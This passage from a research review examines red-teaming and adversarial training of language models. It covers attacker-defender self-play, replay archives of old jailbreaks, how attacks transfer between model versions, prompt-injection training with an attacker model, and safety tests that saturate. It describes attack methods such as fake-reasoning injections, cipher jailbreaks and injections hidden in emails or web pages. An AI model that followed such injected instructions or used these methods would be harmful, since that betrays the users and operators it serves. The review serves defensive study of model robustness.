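All three runs first met the criterion at round 12, though run 1 just missed it at round 8, when its confidence interval reached 0.754. By round 12, the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their variety but had become far more successful against the original defender. Before training, at most 4% of their first attempts had beaten it. In two runs, the attacks became more varied at first, so a short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

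The result is weaker than it appears in the main figures. Attacks became longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Among attacks of similar length, diversity still fell, but the confidence intervals all extended above 0.75. Tava also ended the experiment after seeing that the latest measurements were below the threshold, which makes a positive result more likely. No run used a frozen defender, so the experiment shows that diversity can decline during co-training, but not that co-training causes the decline.

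Vector distances don't measure the number of different tricks very well either. By that measure, runs 1 and 3 retained the same share of their diversity. But in run 1, one family of tricks accounted for 79% of successful attacks by the end, while in run 3 the largest family accounted for only 32%. A developer worried about narrow training data would want to count the different tricks as well as measure distances.

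Yu and colleagues' own method, DACE, rewards variety in attack strategies. It sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and gives the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells. In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the 120 cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. However, DACE's attacker rarely used many of the additional cells. Measured by entropy, which also accounts for how evenly the attacks are spread, DACE's variety was equivalent to using about 32 cells equally often, and MAGIC's to using about 29.

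DACE's collection of earlier successful attacks was far more varied, equivalent to about 74 equally common strategies. This is a good argument for keeping old attacks even when the supply of fresh ones is unlimited, because the archive covers much more of what has worked during training than an attacker's current output does.

### Replaying old failures

Old attacks can also keep the model from forgetting a defence it has already learned. In co-training without them, the defender trains only on the attacks that the attacker currently generates, so it may repeatedly forget and relearn defences, as in the theory section's two-attack game.

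*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) adds a pool of past failures to self-play, a method it calls reflective experience replay. If the defender gives a poor answer, the attack prompt goes into the pool. If the attacker fails to write an effective attack, the harmful goal goes in so the attacker can try it again later. Training mixes examples from the pool with new ones.

The goals should stay useful longer than the prompts. A stored goal doesn't contain a particular attack, so the current attacker can write a new attack for the current defender each time the goal is used. This suggests that a red-team archive should keep the underlying request along with every disguised version of it.

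DACE also replays old attacks, but it tries to keep track of which ones still work. For every stored attack, it counts the successes s and failures f, and estimates the chance of success as:

estimated chance = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

At the start of each round, it multiplies both counts by a number slightly below 1 (0.9 by default), so old results gradually lose influence. To choose attacks for replay, it draws a random value for each one from its range of plausible success rates and takes the highest. This favours attacks that have worked often, but attacks with few trials can also be chosen. Yu and colleagues want to avoid dropping a dangerous attack because of one lucky refusal.

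However, DACE deletes an attack once its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. Suppose a new attack enters the pool with one success, which gives it an estimate of 0.67, and each replay counts as a single trial. If the defender resists the attack in the next round, the estimate falls to 0.49. If the defender resists it again in the following round, the estimate falls to 0.38 and DACE deletes the attack.

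The pool therefore holds mainly attacks that still work or that haven't been tested much. This makes it efficient for finding material the defender can learn from but poorly suited to preventing forgetting, which requires occasional practice on attacks the defender already resists. If the defender became vulnerable to a deleted attack again, testing against the pool would not reveal the problem unless the attacker happened to rediscover that attack. A developer could avoid this by moving such attacks to a separate list instead of deleting them, and retesting a sample each round.

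### Measuring whether defenders forget

Yu and colleagues define forgetting between an earlier step t₀ and a later step t as:

F(t₀, t) = the average over stored attacks x of [ success rate of x at step t − success rate of x at step t₀ ]

The stored attacks are those that succeeded against the defender at step t₀. If F is above some small tolerance, the later defender is more vulnerable to these attacks than the earlier one was, and forgetting has occurred.

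This definition misses the most likely kind of forgetting. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at round 1, 5% at round 2 after the defender has trained on it, and 70% at round 6. The defender has lost almost everything it learned about this attack, but F between rounds 1 and 6 is −10 points, which counts as an improvement. A better baseline would be the attack's lowest success rate since it entered the archive.

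The researchers saved attackers and defenders from different rounds and tested them against each other on HarmBench requests. When a defender faced an attacker from an earlier round, attacks never succeeded more than 1.88% of the time. When both came from the same round, attacks succeeded between 1.56% and 3.44% of the time. Each attacker also did steadily worse against later defenders, so there was no sign that defenders lost defences they had learned in earlier rounds.

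This is the most direct measurement of forgetting among these studies, and it is encouraging. But every defender in the test had trained with the replay pool, so the result doesn't show whether they would have forgotten old attacks without it. The saved attackers also wrote new prompts for the test, so it measured resistance to an old attacker's general style. A defender could pass and still have forgotten how to handle some individual attacks in the archive.

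Remembering old attacks also doesn't fully protect a model from a different kind of attack. DACE trains only on single prompts. When Yu and colleagues used X-Teaming against DACE's Qwen2.5-7B defender, at least one of 10 multi-turn strategies worked for 79.1% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% before training.

None of these methods determines how much old data to include. DACE adds a batch of replayed attacks to each batch of new ones, and the developer chooses the batch sizes. In ReSI, the system from the first section, the data pool grows as new attacks come in, and the automated search can reduce the share of old ones if they stop being useful. But the search relies on tests, and if those tests don't include the older attacks, a mixture that lets the model forget how to resist them may score as well as one that doesn't.

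## Old attacks tested again on newer models

Running old attacks on a new model requires no training, and researchers have done it with many released models. The re-test shows which recorded attacks still work. It can't reveal unrecorded weaknesses, and it often doesn't show why an attack stopped working.

A tester can resend the stored prompts word for word to check whether they still work on the new model. The tester can instead repeat the method that produced them, with an attacking model writing new prompts for the new target. This checks whether the underlying trick still works, but it doesn't test the stored prompts.

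### Why an old attack stops working

An old attack may fail on a newer model because training has taught the model to handle the harmful request, or because a filter outside the model blocked the prompt. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested several attacks in May 2026 and later repeated them on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. On one set of requests, all four older methods failed every time. On another, two of them never reached the model because OpenAI's filters rejected their very long prompts, so the test did not show how the model itself would have responded.

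A model may also resist a stored prompt because it saw that prompt in training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, found that newer models were much more robust than older ones. It checked in two ways whether the newer models had simply learned the prompts in HarmBench, and concluded that this couldn't explain the whole improvement. Prior exposure is a bigger problem with a developer's own archive, because the developer has deliberately trained the model on it. Holding some attacks back from training gives a fairer test, though near-copies of them may still be in the training data.

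Some models seem to refuse prompts that look like a known attack, whatever the prompts ask for. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, both plain and disguised with 11 known jailbreaks. The disguises raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when the prompts were disguised. Those three may have refused because they recognized the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues also consider that the models may have misunderstood the prompts or that the automated judge made mistakes. A developer can test whether a model is reacting to the disguise by putting a harmless request in it. If the model refuses that too, it has probably learned to avoid the disguise, and a different one may still work.

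### Eleven published attacks on Llama and GPT models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The methods ranged from role-play prompts shared online to conversations over several turns. The researchers applied each method to 60 harmful questions they had written, which gave 660 attacks.

The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models than on older ones, most clearly within a model family. Huang and colleagues credit better safety training, but the test design may also have contributed. When a method had to fit its attacks to a model, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, both fairly old. Attacks fitted to those models would probably be somewhat less effective on any other model, even one that was no safer.

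The results also depend heavily on what counts as success. In this study, an attack succeeded only if the response reflected a correct reading of the harmful question and answered it completely. The researchers labelled 330 GPT-4o-mini responses that contained no stock refusal phrase, and only 73 met this standard. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a figure four and a half times as high. The automated judge they used for the 12 models agreed with the human labels on 95% of these responses, while a judge that always answered "no" would have scored 78%. However, they trained that judge on responses from the same two old models, so it may be less accurate on newer ones.

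*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found similar declines in three of four model families when it tested the same prompts on successive generations of each. The attack success rate fell from 62.4% to 41.2% for Pixtral, from 38.6% to 33.4% for Qwen Omni and from 19.2% to 14.7% for the GPT-5 line. Claude, the fourth family, showed no such decline but was still the hardest to jailbreak. The choice of prompt explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so an overall success rate depends heavily on which prompts are in the archive.

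Huang and colleagues report that smaller models sometimes resisted complicated attacks only because they couldn't follow the instructions, and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. Larger models could follow the instructions, which made them more vulnerable once an attack got past their safety training.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Anthropic. They wrapped multiple-choice science questions in 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, and recorded how much accuracy each Claude model lost. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The experiment measured answer quality, so it doesn't show how often the stronger models would refuse a harmful request in the same cipher.

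An attack that fails on one model can work on a more capable one. Suppose a red-teamer sends checkpoint 1 a request in a cipher and gets gibberish back. A developer that keeps only successful attacks would discard this one, even though checkpoint 2 might be able to read the cipher and answer. Failed attacks that the old model didn't understand are worth keeping, and they are easy to tell apart from those it refused.

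### A newer Claude model that resisted less

Newer models aren't always more robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the study of three Claude models mentioned in the first section. Franco used two methods to attack all three models through an ordinary API, seeing only the text they returned. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the unpromising ones and rewrites the rest based on the target's responses. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback.

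Both methods tried each of 7,826 harmful requests once, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. Five judge models from five companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the response was harmful. The first three rows of the table give success rates as a share of all attempts. The last two rows leave out attempts where the model returned nothing.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
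|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew a response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, responses only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, responses only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from returning nothing to nearly half the prompts. When it did respond, it failed almost as often as Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the differences came from how the models responded, and Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5.

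This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, which may have been stronger. A stronger attacker should raise success rates everywhere, yet tree search succeeded on only 5.5% of child-safety requests against Fable 5.1, compared with 10.2% against Fable 5. This suggests that the models themselves differ, but measuring by how much would require retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker. Second, the ranking depends partly on how many judges must vote that an attack succeeded. If one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the least robust model, though Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold.

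These attacks were new prompts made with old methods. The closest thing to an archive was a set of six fixed ways to disguise a prompt, such as encoded text and role-play templates. Franco tried these only on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 46,956 attempts on each model. They succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, far less often than tree search did.

### Why resistance can fall between versions

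An effort to reduce over-refusal may be part of the explanation. Fable 5.1 answered many more of the attack prompts than Fable 5, and a model that answers more has more chances to give a harmful answer. But this can't explain the persuasion results, which hardly change when the count includes only answered prompts.

A new release can also fix one weakness and introduce another. Fable 5.1 improved on child-safety requests under tree search but became much easier to persuade. Attacks on requests about psychological manipulation succeeded against it 45.6% of the time, the highest rate for any subject and model in the study. Attacks on requests for exploit development succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. An archive built from Opus 4.8's failures would have contained many attacks that Fable 5.1 resists and few that succeed against it.

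*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by language models, cites evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety, and does so unevenly across categories. In three of the model families it covers, the gap between working code and secure code widened in a middle version before narrowing again. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed the widening, which is a good reason to re-test an archive on every checkpoint.

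*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compared four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models and found that Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack in all three runs. Its release coincided with a change of architecture, but three runs are too few to be confident about the ranking, let alone the cause. Attacks that drew harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have inflated these rates by 6 to 16 times.

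### When an attack carries over to another model

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict which attacks transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt 10 times, and an automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. They defined an attack's strength against a model as its average score, so an attack that works reliably is stronger than one that works occasionally.

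They also measured how similarly two models represent text. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal activations at the end of every prompt. For each prompt, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations. This gave each model a set of links between prompts:

similarity = number of links both models share / number of links found in at least one model

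A similarity of 1 would mean that the two models group the prompts identically, but values above 0.5 were rare.

An attack's strength against one model was always a good predictor of whether it would work on a very similar model, but sometimes a poor one for less similar models. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. When Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong against the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, and the same happened with two other pairs. The imitators' training data included none of the other models' answers to harmful requests. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent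 text, and that gaps in safety training are only part of the problem.

Neighbouring checkpoints of one model are probably very similar by this measure, so a strong attack on one is likely to work on the next. A model built from a new base may be much less similar, which could explain the low transfer between Gemma generations, though nobody seems to have measured their similarity to check. The prediction for neighbouring checkpoints is less certain when the attacks come from a red-team archive, because the developer has usually trained the new checkpoint to resist them, and Angell and colleagues didn't test models before and after such training. Still, their results are another reason to record how often each attack worked.

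Transfer also depends on how robust the original target was. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models working as agents, using prompt injections in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final response to the user gave no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The organizers then ran 2,679 of the successful ones on all 13 models and two others, leaving out computer-use attacks for models that couldn't process images.

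The 44 stored attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to work on a well-defended model, so it also works on more models. The sample of 44 attacks is small, and the transfer rates may be inflated because contestants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against others.

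If a developer's models become more robust with each round, attacks from early checkpoints are likely to go stale first, because they must transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one. Attacks that beat the most robust checkpoint are the most valuable to keep. They are also useful for testing the developer's smaller models, which may be less robust.

Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the organizers repeated them on the same model, which is more evidence that some apparent staleness is due to chance. Repeated attacks on Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time, about as often as on some of the weaker models.

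### Attacks tuned against one of the models being compared

In the same re-test, attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favors the newer model, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

Maple and colleagues consider this kind of comparison unfair, and their benchmark excludes any model that helped to create or tune the attacks. They discovered too late that a version of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, had helped to write the prompts for one of the 11 attacks. If a share R of its responses to the attacks was unsafe, dropping that attack would lower R by at most (1 − R)/10, so a rate of 40% could fall by no more than six percentage points.

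A similar calculation works for Gemini. The organizers kept at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on it again, about 36% of the others must have worked too. At most 19% of those others worked on Gemini 3 Pro, so most of the improvement on these attacks isn't due to the unfair selection.

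A red-team archive like the one in the 1,000-attack example is a much more extreme case. To compare two checkpoints fairly, a developer could collect the same number of attacks against each and run all of them on both, or use attacks developed against an unrelated model.

Maple and colleagues also couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers for the 11 attacks they tested. Some of those papers used older, more vulnerable models, or counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success. A low rate on a new model is therefore weak evidence of progress if the only earlier figure comes from a paper that used different models and standards.

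### Attackers that adapt to the new model

Even a fair set of fixed attacks can give a false sense of security. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on training models on existing attacks, and adaptive attackers beat all three almost every time. The researchers note that the same thing had happened with image classifiers. They add that defences that almost always withstood the attacks in public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new ones.

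An automated attacker can miss weaknesses as well. Nasr and colleagues also invited more than 500 people to attack the defences. On a selection of shared scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time.

Franco's adaptive attacks succeeded far less often, in fewer than one attempt in ten. The Claude models may be much more robust than the 12 defences, but the attackers also differed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and chose the attack most likely to break each defence, whereas Franco's tree search went only three steps deep. The low rates therefore measure Claude's resistance to a limited attack, and a more determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

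Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition with new scenarios and the latest models because they expected any fixed set of attacks to become outdated quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has since run several more times, most recently in August 2026. Stored attacks from the competition are still useful to developers. OpenAI, for example, has re-run some on its own models.

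## What developers report from training production models

Most of the training experiments described so far used small research models, but OpenAI has published a detailed account of similar training at full scale. It covers GPT-Red, the attacker model from the first section, and GPT-5.6, a production model from July 2026 that trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety run.

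OpenAI tested its own models, mostly on private benchmarks. It also doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement those attacks caused.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. In a typical exercise, the defender is an agent working on an ordinary task, and GPT-Red may change one thing the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. One round of self-play goes as follows:

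1. The system picks a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to a stranger's website.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did and revises the draft.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automated checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
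5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

Because of step 2, GPT-Red can tailor its attacks to a new model even after its own training has ended. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it revised its attacks based on the defender's behaviour than when it made independent attempts.

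GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against many defenders, including GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models. In preliminary runs with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as some attackers did in the academic co-training studies. A varied group of defenders made this less likely, because an attack that beat one might fail on another.

### How well attacks carry over between defenders

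Wallace and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which an attacker tried to make a defender, a model from the GPT-5 series, break its system or developer instructions. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. The defenders trained through self-play improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests.

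This result agrees with the academic studies, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to the current defender. The frozen attackers had only a prompt, so the self-play attacker was probably more skilled as well as more up to date. A fairer comparison would include an attacker that is trained and then frozen, which is how OpenAI used GPT-Red for GPT-5.6.

The researchers then tested attackers saved at different points in self-play against defenders saved at different points. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at beating nearly every defender, old or new, and the earliest attackers were poor. Crude messages telling the model to ignore its instructions tended to appear early in training, and more elaborate attacks came later. Archived attacks may therefore be weak partly because the attackers that produced them were weak, regardless of how the model has changed since. Old attackers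 are also a poor test of forgetting, because a defender could lose some of its defences and still resist them.

Attackers trained against a fixed defender did better mainly against that defender and worse against others. They were also more likely to repeat the same strategy. If this holds generally, attacks from an attacker trained against one frozen checkpoint will go out of date sooner than attacks from one trained against a series of checkpoints.

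In another experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. Wallace and colleagues then tested the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's specific weaknesses. That is useful in a red-teamer, but the more closely an attack is tailored to one model, the less reason there is to expect it to work on the next.

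They also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT models that it hadn't trained against. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The later models were more robust to these attacks, but many still worked on them. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so many of these attacks were probably transferring from a stronger model to a weaker one. Attacks in a red-team archive have to transfer from weaker models to stronger ones, which the human competition in the previous section suggests is harder.

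### Whether GPT-5.6 trained on old attacks

In its post announcing GPT-Red, OpenAI says that GPT-Red finished training before it generated prompt injections for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's skill at attacking therefore came from GPT-5.6's predecessors and the defenders it trained alongside. This makes GPT-5.6 look like a good test of whether attacks learned on earlier models help a later one.

The attacks themselves may have been newer. The paper doesn't identify the model GPT-Red was attacking when it wrote them. OpenAI generated prompts "during RL training", which could mean that GPT-Red was querying GPT-5.6 as it learned. But OpenAI also measured how often each attack in a set succeeded against "a defender model" and sorted the set by strength, which sounds more like a collection prepared in advance.

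The difference matters to a developer with an archive of attacks. If GPT-Red wrote the attacks against GPT-5.5 or older models, then GPT-5.6 became robust by training on stale attacks. If GPT-Red wrote them against GPT-5.6, only the attacker's training was old, and the result is better evidence for keeping a good attacker than for keeping its past attacks.

Under either reading, an attacker that has stopped learning can apparently still produce useful training data for the next model. This is uncertain because GPT-5.6 also had other safety training and differed from its predecessors in many other ways.

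OpenAI had been training models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the post. GPT-5.6 is therefore the latest in a series of models trained against successively stronger attackers, all of which may have contributed to its robustness.

### Stored and fresh attacks on GPT-5.6

The table shows GPT-5.6's main results on prompt injections, given as the share of attacks or attempts that it resisted.

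| Attacks | Stored or fresh | GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning, from a specialized attacker | Stored | 95.9% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Stored | 100% |
| GPT-Red in the same competition's scenarios | Fresh | More than 96% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and held-out datasets and domains | Stored | Between 50% and 89% |

Fake-reasoning attacks plant text that imitates a model's private reasoning. The model mistakes this text for its own reasoning and follows it. An early version of GPT-Red discovered these attacks, and GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them.

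The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% spans several releases, and OpenAI chose GPT-5.1 for comparison because that model hadn't been trained on attacks from strong automated red-teamers. The improvement over a more recent model was smaller. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's message, GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest version) failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

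The second and third rows are more informative about stale tests. GPT-5.6 resisted every stored attack from the competition, although one was mistakenly graded as a success. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the same scenarios, slightly under 4% of attempts succeeded. A developer who only re-ran the stored attacks would have found no remaining weakness.

A rate just under 4% can still be serious, because attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, 25 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, and some scenarios may be much harder than others, so this is only an illustration.)

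However, the stored and fresh attacks differed in more than age, because GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the people in the competition. Against GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the people. To measure the effect of age alone, OpenAI could take the attacks GPT-Red developed against GPT-5.1, run them unchanged on GPT-5.6, and compare them with GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6.

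Fresh attacks could also succeed less or more often in real use than in this test. OpenAI tested the model without the other protections in its products, which makes attacks look more successful. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an equally skilled attacker with a different style might do better.

The last row of the table shows that stored attacks aren't necessarily easy. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back at least one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, but never more than 89%. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

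So a developer can keep a stored test difficult for a while by selecting the strongest attacks and keeping them out of training. The result also suggests that training on weak attacks can teach a model to resist stronger ones, at least when both come from the same attacker. This is encouraging for training on archived attacks, since older attacks tend to be weaker.

The defender is rewarded for finishing its task, which should discourage over-refusal. OpenAI says that targeted tests showed no problem with over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected.

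### Known jailbreaks and new ones

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a test in which attackers use multi-turn jailbreaks and adapt to the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as its recent predecessors, although it had improved greatly on the kind of attack that GPT-Red supplied for its training. OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak test and describes the results as only a rough guide, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

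The card also says that OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI improved its protections.

Over the same period, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.6's protections in several rounds. After each round, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones.

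These two cases concern the whole system, including filters that block harmful answers, so they don't show what safety training achieves by itself. The institute's testers also had information hidden from ordinary attackers, such as the safety monitor's reasoning. Still, the cases illustrate that a perfect score on known attacks may be weak evidence of safety against new ones. Just before each new round, a test using every attack the institute had already reported would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

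Something similar happens with ordinary mistakes, when nobody is trying to fool the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations where users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The new model repeated the reported errors much less often than GPT-5.5 did, but it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. It had evidently made new errors in place of some of the old ones, so counting only the reported errors would have exaggerated the improvement.

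### Weaknesses found in one model and addressed in the next

For biology, OpenAI reports adding training data in areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much. The table shows how often each model avoided giving an unsafe answer to two kinds of risky request, and how often it avoided refusing harmless ones.

| Requests | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
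| Dual use (could help or harm) | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor but was slightly less safe on the other two kinds. The added data may have mainly reduced over-refusal, or may have moved the model along the usual trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require a version trained only on the old data. Either way, the remaining failures had changed. Over-refusal was GPT-5.4's biggest problem in this table, and data aimed at that model's failures would have had little left to correct in GPT-5.6.

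Anthropic has described a slower version of the same process. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says it dealt with several weaknesses, including some in child safety, largely by changing the instructions its chat product gives the model. It was also working to address them when training later models. As described in the previous section, Fable 5.1 resists some child-safety attacks better. This is consistent with Anthropic's account but doesn't show that training on the earlier failures caused the improvement.

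Google has also fine-tuned Gemini on prompt injections and evaluated Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks. Wallace and colleagues count this work among earlier efforts that either prompted an attacker model or trained one on narrow goals in a few settings. Google says it continuously searches for new kinds of attack on its Workspace products, with internal teams and outside programs contributing to a catalogue, much like a red-team archive that keeps growing.

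### Replacing tests that models have learned to pass

OpenAI's system cards show how quickly a fixed safety test can stop distinguishing between models. Two of its tests used known prompt injections. One, called Connectors, covered attacks in material from connected services. The other used stronger attacks of much the same format in web searches and function calls. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

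| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Connectors lost most of its value as a test in a single release. According to the GPT-Red paper, GPT-5.2 was the first model to train on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, and those attacks may account for part of the jump. The stronger attacks remained informative for longer, even though their format had hardly changed, so making an old test harder can keep it useful.

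By September, OpenAI had dropped both tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that recent models had saturated them, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. The card uses evaluations based on GPT-Red instead. Resistance to indirect prompt injections, which reach the model through other people's content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%, so OpenAI considers that newer test saturated as well.

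Anthropic reports the same problem in its card for Mythos 5.1, which says that its evaluation of automated influence campaigns appears saturated. The evaluation measures how well the model can carry out a campaign, so a high score indicates risk rather than safety. A saturated test of this kind can no longer measure how much more dangerous a new model has become.

Dropping a saturated safety test has a cost, because a later model may start to fail it again. Several results in the GPT-5.6 card show this happening:

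| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, difficult prompts | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Mental health, simulated conversations | 97.5% | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 95.5% | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

A developer who had retired the extremism test after GPT-5.4, the third model in a row with a perfect score, would have missed the drop in GPT-5.5's score. That drop may be partly chance, since the scores are consistent with a test of only 53 prompts, of which GPT-5.5 would have failed four. The mental health score dropped much more but recovered in the next model, while the drop in the self-harm score persisted.

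The extremism prompts come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. After an earlier set of tests became saturated, OpenAI built these benchmarks from cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The benchmarks are also biased against the models whose failures supplied the cases.

OpenAI acknowledges the same bias in a newer test. It tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that GPT-Red and other attacker models had written to beat past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how the set was built. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, which helps to show whether Astra has learned more than one attacker's style. The comparison is still unfair, because that attacker also targeted the older models.

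Astra also did better than earlier models in a multi-turn test, where attackers adapt to the model they face. A model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a given number of attempts. The attackers were quite different from those used in training, so this result is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the result on the fixed set.

OpenAI still re-runs jailbreaks from previous testing periods to check that Astra resists them, and uses its latest attacker models to search for new ones.

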